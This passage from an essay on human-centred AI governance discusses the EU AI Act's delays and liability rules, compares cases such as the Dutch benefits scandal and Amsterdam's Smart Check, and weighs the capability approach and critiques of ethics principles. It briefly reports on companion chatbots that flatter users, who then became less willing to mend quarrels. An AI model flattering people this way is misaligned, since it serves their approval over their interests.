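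They also doubt that passing a law can make people trust AI. Their review of research on AI in the public sector suggests that people's trust depends partly on the institution that uses the system. For example, a CE mark on the Dutch risk model would not have given parents a good reason to trust the benefits office.

*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* offers a more favourable reading of the Act. Hardly anyone can examine an AI system personally, so people need signs of quality that others vouch for, much as they rely on lifts without inspecting the cables. The provider certifies the system, the CE mark shows that it is certified, and regulators oversee the certification.

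This is a good defence of certification in general. No system is free of risk, and Laux and colleagues do not show that a law could do without a notion of acceptable risk. But people trust lifts because someone other than the manufacturer inspects them, and because a falling lift is obvious to everyone. The loan firm, by contrast, assesses itself, and an applicant whom the model wrongly refused looks just like one who would not have repaid.

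### The case for the Act, and the complaint that it demands too much

The best argument for the Act is that it produces evidence before people are harmed. Its defenders at the Commission acknowledge that existing law gives some protection, but argue that it is not enough when nobody can find out why a system made a decision. The Dutch scandal supports them. The tax authority left the data protection regulator misinformed about its use of nationality for almost two years. If the law had required the benefits office to keep technical documentation and logs, the regulator could have checked the authority's claims against them. Under the amended Act, bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain such documents through the supervisory authority.

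The duty to look for bias might have exposed the use of nationality too. The Act also lets organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The amendment extended this permission from providers of high-risk systems to their deployers and to other AI systems. But the Act would probably have done less against the debts than against the discrimination, because the all-or-nothing rule was not part of the model. An impact assessment might have described what a false accusation does to a poor family, but the office could have filed it and carried on.

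By contrast, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates and that its requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding. She calls this year's changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has only given itself more time. The EU's own lawmakers have conceded that compliance was more burdensome than expected, and most European companies are small.

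Article 9 shows how the requirements can become excessive. It requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks as far as is technically feasible. A firm could nearly always buy more data and wrongly refuse slightly fewer applicants, so a literal reading would require it to spend another million euros to help ten people. The article allows some judgement because it covers only risks that the firm can "reasonably" reduce, but a cautious lawyer may still advise the firm to spend the money or abandon the product. If the firm abandoned a good diagnostic tool, patients would lose its benefits.

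Raposo and the Act's other critics can both be right, because a provider may spend heavily on documentation that changes nothing for the people its model rejects. The amount of documentation a law requires is a poor measure of how much it hinders innovation or benefits the public. Measuring either properly would require observing the law in operation.

### Postponed to 2027 and 2028

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force less than a week earlier, postponed them.

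| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as credit, welfare and hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union said it delayed the duties mainly because the standards were late and member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. The standards organisations had missed their original 2025 target and were still at work in April 2026. The Commission had proposed to link the start of the duties to the availability of standards, with a final deadline. The adopted law sets fixed dates instead, so if the standards are late again, providers will have to comply without the presumption of conformity.

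The Act treats older systems more leniently. A firm that puts a loan model on the market before December 2027 can keep selling it without meeting the new duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. This spares companies from rebuilding products that already work, but it also gives them a reason to avoid major improvements, which would make the new duties apply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

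The amendment also softened the duty to train staff. Organisations had to do their best to ensure that employees who work with AI understood it sufficiently. They must now take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level of it. Deployers of high-risk systems will still have to choose competent people to oversee them.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, the right to an explanation took effect on 2 August 2026, and the amendment did not move that date. But the right covers only decisions that rely on high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not apply until December 2027. A bank could argue that the right covers no decisions until then, or perhaps until later if its model is old, and courts will have to decide whether that is correct.

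Nobody can therefore say yet whether the Act makes people better off. Some companies may already follow the rules voluntarily, but they are likely to be the most careful ones, so their results would be weak evidence of how the law will affect the rest.

### Who pays for the harm

The Act gives victims no right to damages, and the Commission had planned a separate law to help them. Its 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

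Member states must write the EU's revised Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers pay for damage from defects even if they were not at fault. Courts can presume a defect if a product did not meet safety rules meant to prevent the harm that occurred, so a breach of the AI Act may help a victim win a claim.

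The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. A patient could claim if she lost her sight because a defective screening system had cleared her. So could the family of someone driven to suicide by a defective chatbot, if they could prove that the chatbot was the cause. The directive does not cover discrimination or purely financial losses. The applicant whom the loan model wrongly refused has to rely on equality law, the GDPR or ordinary national liability rules, and she may have to prove a fault in a model she has never seen.

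## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The nine cases differ in how many requirements the organisations met and in what became of the people affected.

| Case | Met on paper | Met in fact | What happened to people | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mulching satire | Fairness, accountability, transparency | The same three, read narrowly, but not the EU group's list | A fictional company kills old people for food | A justified purpose |
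| Dutch childcare benefits | Human oversight, since officials decided every flagged case | None in full | The tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and pushed many into poverty | Proportionate repayment and working redress |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | Nearly all | Most, but not fairness and probably not robustness | The model flagged 408 applications before the city stopped it; it may or may not have been worse than caseworkers | Welfare recipients' agreement to the project |
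| Clinics in Thailand and Kenya | Nearly all | Nearly all in the later trials, but not robustness in the first Thai clinics | Screening sped up and clinicians made better decisions, but no study showed healthier patients | Specialists, transport, and staff who acted on alerts |
| Oversight experiments | Oversight and explanations | A fair model in one version, but overseers who rarely improved on it | Recruiters and bankers still discriminated | Tests of the overseers and feedback on their decisions |
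| Companion chatbots | Possibly all seven | Five of seven, for an invented flattering app | People preferred advice that made them less willing to mend a quarrel | A duty to put users' interests above their approval |
| Delivery platforms | Human oversight, which Foodinho and Uber both claimed | Few at Foodinho | Couriers lost shifts and accounts, and better software need not raise their pay | A fair share of the gains and the power to bargain for it |
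| Medicine | Principles much like the EU group's | Mostly, where law and professional bodies enforce them | Patients have strong protection, but doctors committed grave abuses despite their codes | In AI development: a duty to serve, licences and sanctions |
| EU AI Act | Most, as legal duties for high-risk systems | Unknown until those duties apply, from December 2027 | Unknown | A right to have a decision corrected and a duty to consult people |

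No real organisation in these cases demonstrably met all seven requirements and still left people clearly worse off. The worst harm came from the Dutch tax authority, which met none of them in full. The Kenyan clinics came close to meeting them all, and their trial found no sign of harm. The evidence that people need more than these requirements comes mostly from asking what would still have been wrong if each organisation had met the ones it missed. For example, Foodinho could have corrected every error in its couriers' scores without raising their pay per delivery.

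The cases also differ in whether the people affected want what the deployer wants, and whether they can avoid the system. A patient in a Thai clinic wants the nurse to find any disease, and she can refuse the test. A welfare applicant in Amsterdam gains little from a fraud score and can't apply to another city hall instead. When both sides wanted the same thing, the cases mostly lacked practical resources, such as enough specialists or a fast internet connection, but when they didn't, people mainly lacked ways to influence or contest what the deployer did.

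### Five further conditions

A system needs a purpose that its deployer can justify to the people it affects, which is a stricter test than being lawful. The mulching satire is an extreme example, but Smart Check is better evidence because welfare recipients objected to a real and lawful aim. The clinics don't support this condition, since nobody disputes that finding eye disease is worthwhile. The Dutch benefits office also had a reasonable aim in checking claims, and the harm came from how it checked them.

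A system also has to fit the setting in which people use it. The clinics are the main evidence, but Smart Check's threshold was also wrong for ordinary applicants, and a loan officer with 96 seconds per file can provide little oversight. The robustness requirement covers part of this condition, but not all of it, such as having enough eye specialists. Companion chatbots are an exception, because the problem with the flattering ones is that they suit their setting too well.

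The people affected need a say that includes the power to refuse. Amsterdam's Participation Council could improve Smart Check but not stop it, and Uber's drivers gained information but no influence over fares. Having a say is part of what makes an outcome human-centred, so it is necessary by definition. It does not necessarily leave people better off, and the German and Finnish studies of worker representation found little effect on pay. The power to refuse also protects people only from harms they can see. Chatbot users can refuse at any time, but many choose a chatbot that flatters them.

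A fair share of the gains has the narrowest support of the conditions. It matters mainly on the delivery platforms, where it is very important because couriers depend on the app for their living. None of the other cases really tests it. A single platform might also struggle to provide it, since higher fares for Uber drivers led to more driving until hourly earnings fell back.

Enforcement and redress have the widest support across the cases. Dutch parents had no effective way to undo a wrongful debt, and Foodinho had barely changed its practices three years after a regulator's order. Medicine made some of its largest improvements after judges and legislators stepped in. Redress is already on the EU group's list, so the further condition is that someone other than the deployer can enforce it. Smart Check is a partial exception, because the city stopped it without a regulator's order, though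 another alderman could have let it continue.

### Rights as a minimum

*Human-centricity in AI governance* (Sigfrids et al., 2023) makes a similar argument about fundamental rights. It objects that policy documents use "human-centred" mainly to mean respect for rights, which are necessary but not sufficient for human flourishing. Rights, it argues, set a minimum for human dignity but do not describe a good life. A city could respect every right of its welfare applicants and still never consider using AI to find people who are entitled to benefits but haven't applied.

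They want policy to combine three views. A user-centred view of the bank's loan model is about whether the officer can work with it. A community-centred view covers what applicants and their neighbourhoods expect of it. A society-centred view also covers wider effects, such as the power of the company that supplies the model and the environmental harm from running it. Each view can leave out something serious. For instance, residents of one neighbourhood might be pleased with a model that shifts loans away from the next one, and a regulator concerned with the whole economy might overlook both neighbourhoods.

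To bring these views together, Sigfrids and colleagues recommend involving citizens in decisions about AI, partly through online tools. Their best example is vTaiwan, a consultation process for drafting digital legislation. By 2018 people had used it to discuss 26 national issues, and more than 80% of these had led to decisive government action. Iceland's 2011 attempt to draft a constitution with public contributions did not produce one. The Taiwanese figure shows that consultation can influence a government, but not that the resulting laws made people better off. Sigfrids and colleagues argue for a way of governing AI but do not test it.

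Calvano, Curci and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about trustworthiness in *Building Symbiotic Artificial Intelligence*, a review from Italy of 58 papers on the EU's AI Act. They looked for principles for "symbiotic" AI, meaning systems that work closely and continuously with people so that both improve, and found four: transparency, fairness, a suitable level of automation, and protection, which covers privacy, safety and security. They concluded that trustworthiness spans all four but is "not a sufficient condition" for symbiosis.

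The review's statement is weak support for the claim about human-centred AI. The review backs it by citing an earlier paper with some of the same authors, and most of the research it covers discusses the law without testing any system. Symbiosis is also a different aim, because it concerns the person who works with the AI. A bank officer could work very well with a model that wrongly refuses people loans.

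### What people should gain: the capability approach

The capability approach, which the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed, gives a fuller account of what AI should do for people. It judges policies by what people are able to do and be. As Ratti and Graves (2025) explain in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, its main distinction is between functionings, which are what a person achieves, such as being well nourished, and capabilities, which are the functionings she could realistically choose. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving both go without food, but only the person fasting could choose to eat.

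Whether a resource gives people a capability depends on "conversion factors", which can be personal, social or environmental. A bicycle expands what people can do in the Netherlands, with its cycle paths, but achieves little in a desert. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, express the idea in a formula based on Sen's notation:

b = f(x; s, c)

Here *x* is the resources a person has, *s* is the conditions of her society, *c* is her own characteristics, and *f* is the way she chooses to use her resources. The result, *b*, is her functionings. Her freedom is the set of all *b* she could reach by choosing among the resources and uses open to her.

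Suppose two women with diabetic eye disease get the same correct result from a free AI screening. One lives near a specialist, so she can have treatment and keep her job. The other lives a day's journey away and would be dismissed for missing work, so she has to choose between treatment and her job. An audit of the model would not detect this difference, because it lies in *s*.

The approach also explains why legal rights alone are not enough. Nussbaum argues in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* that a society has secured a right only when people are in a position to exercise it. Women who risk violence if they leave home do not really have the right to take part in politics, even if the constitution grants it. Dutch parents faced a milder version of this problem. They could object to a demand for repayment, but delays and the courts' strict interpretation made that right nearly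 worthless.

Nussbaum and Sen are also wary of measuring welfare by satisfaction, because people adapt their wishes to unjust circumstances. A courier who has never had sick pay may not miss it. The flattered chatbot user's case differs slightly, since the product itself helps to shape what she likes, but her approval is unreliable for a similar reason.

In Nussbaum's approach, however, governments should secure capabilities and let citizens decide whether to use them. The Amish, for example, can support everyone's right to vote while believing that they themselves should not vote. A companion app could therefore be acceptable for a man who prefers it to human company, as long as it doesn't make him less able to find or keep friends.

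Nussbaum proposes ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; living with concern for other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment. The eye clinics affect bodily health, and companion chatbots affect practical reason and affiliation. Control over one's environment includes taking part in political choices, as in the Participation Council case, and being able to use one's own judgement at work, as in the couriers' case. Nussbaum argues that a society should not neglect one capability to promote the others, so cheap deliveries could not make up for couriers' lack of control.

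A 2019 survey cited by London and Heidari found that roughly half of the frameworks for ethical AI did not mention benefit to people. Bondi and colleagues (2021), in *Envisioning Communities*, hold that AI designed around capabilities should do more than increase total welfare and respect legal rights. London and Heidari add that real help must advance a person's own plans, because help she has no use for can become paternalism or domination.

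An auditor could apply some of this by examining the conversion factors, as Ratti and Graves recommend. For the eye-screening model, the auditor would start from the promised benefit, preventing blindness, and find out which patients could reach a hospital. This would expose problems that an accuracy test misses. But Nussbaum leaves it to each society to set the minimum level of each capability, and measuring a change in what people *could* do is harder than counting what they did.

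### Could a longer list be enough?

A defender of lists could answer that the requirements are insufficient only because the current list is too short. If a good outcome also needs a justified purpose and a fair share of the gains, someone should add those conditions. The High-Level Expert Group on AI never claimed that its seven requirements were exhaustive, and the list can grow whenever a case reveals another missing condition, until it is sufficient.

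The objection is logically correct, but a hospital would not learn what to do from a list that simply required a good outcome. To be useful, the objection must claim that a longer list could guarantee a good outcome while containing only requirements that an organisation can check before it uses the system.

| Condition | Who would have to meet it | What an auditor could check before launch |
|---|---|---|
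| Justified purpose | Deployers, lawmakers and the people affected | Whether the use is banned, but not who is right about a disputed one |
| Fit with the setting | Providers, deployers and governments | Most of it, through a trial on site |
| A say, with the power to refuse | Deployers or governments grant it, and the people affected use it | Whether the power exists, but not how people will use it |
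| Fair share of the gains | Deployers, unions and lawmakers | The agreed terms, but not the eventual gains |
| Enforcement and redress | Regulators and courts | The rules and budgets, but not how well they will work |

One reply is that some of these conditions depend on institutions. Changing Google's model won't train more retinal specialists, and updating software won't give a country quick and fair courts. A list of requirements for AI products alone therefore can't be sufficient. This doesn't rule out a sufficient list that is also addressed to governments, like the second part of the OECD's recommendation, because such a list could include having enough doctors. The United Nations Development Programme's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025) likewise puts people's choices at the centre of its account of AI. Its recommendations include modernising education and health systems, according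 to IISD's *Human Development Report 2025 Shows AI's Potential to Reignite Development* (2025).

A second reply is that the right measure of fairness can depend on context. Amsterdam could not have looked one up for its applicants, because reasonable measures conflicted and the choice depended on how a wrongful investigation affects people there. Sen and Nussbaum disagree about a similar problem, whether the capability approach needs a definite list of capabilities. Sen (2004), in *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, declines to provide a "fixed and final" list, because people have to select and weigh capabilities through public discussion for each purpose. Nussbaum replies that the approach gives little guidance without a definite list, since some freedoms conflict and others are harmful, such as a company's freedom to pollute. Her list is open to revision and deliberately abstract,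 so that each country can fill in the details. She notes that a rule on free speech that suits Germany might be too restrictive for the United States.

Nussbaum's solution shows that this reply succeeds against a universal checklist, but not against a general list that people complete locally. A list can name fairness in general terms and require each deployer to choose a measure, defend it publicly and test it. But it can't both apply everywhere and be precise enough for an auditor to tick off without further judgement.

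The strongest reply is that some conditions are decisions that belong to the people affected. A list of requirements can include "welfare recipients have agreed", but only the recipients can make that true. If officials correctly predicted that the recipients would agree and went ahead without asking, the recipients would still have had no say. Similarly, a marriage certificate has a space for each person's signature, but forging the signatures perfectly does not make the couple married.

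This shows that nobody can complete the list on other people's behalf, but not that those people's agreement would be enough. The people affected may disagree, and a majority may approve something terrible, as in the town that votes for mulching. Future applicants can't be asked at all. A defender could still include agreement as one item among many, but the list would then partly describe a political process that might end in refusal.

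Chance is another reason why even a very long list of requirements could at most secure people's opportunities. Nussbaum points out that a just society can give everyone access to what supports health, but nobody can make everyone healthy. Similarly, a woman may get a loan on fair terms for a café and lose everything in a flood.

London and Heidari claim to have found sufficient conditions for a system to benefit people meaningfully. But their model takes account of each person's freedom, well-being and life plans, which a developer cannot learn by inspecting the software. They also do not intend anyone to automate compliance with their criteria, and expect serious ethical and technical difficulties if someone tries.

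### Are the principles useless?

Munn (2022) would consider even a longer list a waste of effort. *The uselessness of AI ethics* calls ethical principles for AI meaningless, isolated and toothless. They are meaningless because anyone can interpret them to suit themselves; even the oil and gas industry promotes AI in the name of sustainability. They are isolated because the engineers who are supposed to apply them work in an industry that mostly ignores ethics, as do their degree courses. In one study Munn cites, developers at five companies all said that ethics was important but that their own work did not take it into account.

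Munn calls the principles toothless because nothing happens to a company that violates them. In 2019 Google announced an outside council to review its AI work, but the council would have had no power to veto a project. He also thinks the principles are dangerous, because they use up money and expertise that could go to better work, and because they give companies an excuse to delay regulation. *Algorithmic accountability*, by the digital rights group Access Now, raises a related concern that too much focus on ethics distracts from turning the principles into enforceable law.

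The principles had some use in the EU, which has since turned several of them into law. But more than eight years will have passed between the EU group's guidelines and the first duties for high-risk systems, which supports Munn's argument. His evidence is also stronger against unenforced voluntary lists than against principles in general. In Amsterdam, a commitment to fairness led officials to run the tests that revealed bias in both the model and the caseworkers.

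Munn proposes two alternatives. The broader one is a concern for justice, which would have companies work with the groups AI harms most and confront the concentration of power in the industry. The narrower one is practical work on accuracy, documentation, audits and penalties. Both are good proposals, but much of their content is already on the EU group's list, which includes involving affected people, auditing and redress. One of the audit methods he recommends also checks a system against the organisation's own principles. His argument therefore works better against publishing principles without acting on them than against having principles.

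The conditions on published lists could be necessary even if the lists themselves were useless. Similarly, careful driving prevents accidents, even though a sign that says "drive carefully" may change nobody's driving.

### Is "human-centred" the right aim?

Some critics find the aim itself too vague. Sigfrids and colleagues argue that "human-centred" gives governments little practical guidance without an agreed definition. Calvano and colleagues found that researchers often use "human-centred" and "human-centric" interchangeably, although the two can refer to different approaches. Munn objects to the word "human" because people in power have often treated some groups as less than human, so a promise to benefit humanity may hide who is left out.

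A test that refers to everyone a particular system affects answers much of this objection. It is still vague in places, such as how to weigh a welfare applicant's privacy against a taxpayer's money. But it is clear enough to show that the treatment of the Dutch parents was wrong, and a more exact definition would probably just settle disputed questions by stipulation.

Human-centredness may also be too narrow an aim. The computing that helps people communicate and trade also produces carbon emissions, as Munn points out, and harms other creatures. Sigfrids and colleagues suggest that "planet-centricity" might be a better concept, though they do not develop it. For the environment, the two aims may differ little in practice, because people's welfare depends on the environment and the EU group's list already covers it.

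Animals are a harder problem. Suppose a pig farm installs an AI system that makes pork cheaper and the work safer, and lets the farm keep twice as many pigs in the same space. The workers, neighbours and customers all approve. The outcome is human-centred, because the people affected are better off, their rights are intact and they have had a say, but the pigs are worse off. Nussbaum's list includes living with concern for animals, but as something people should be able to do. Anyone who thinks the pigs' suffering matters in itself has to judge the system by its effects on them too.
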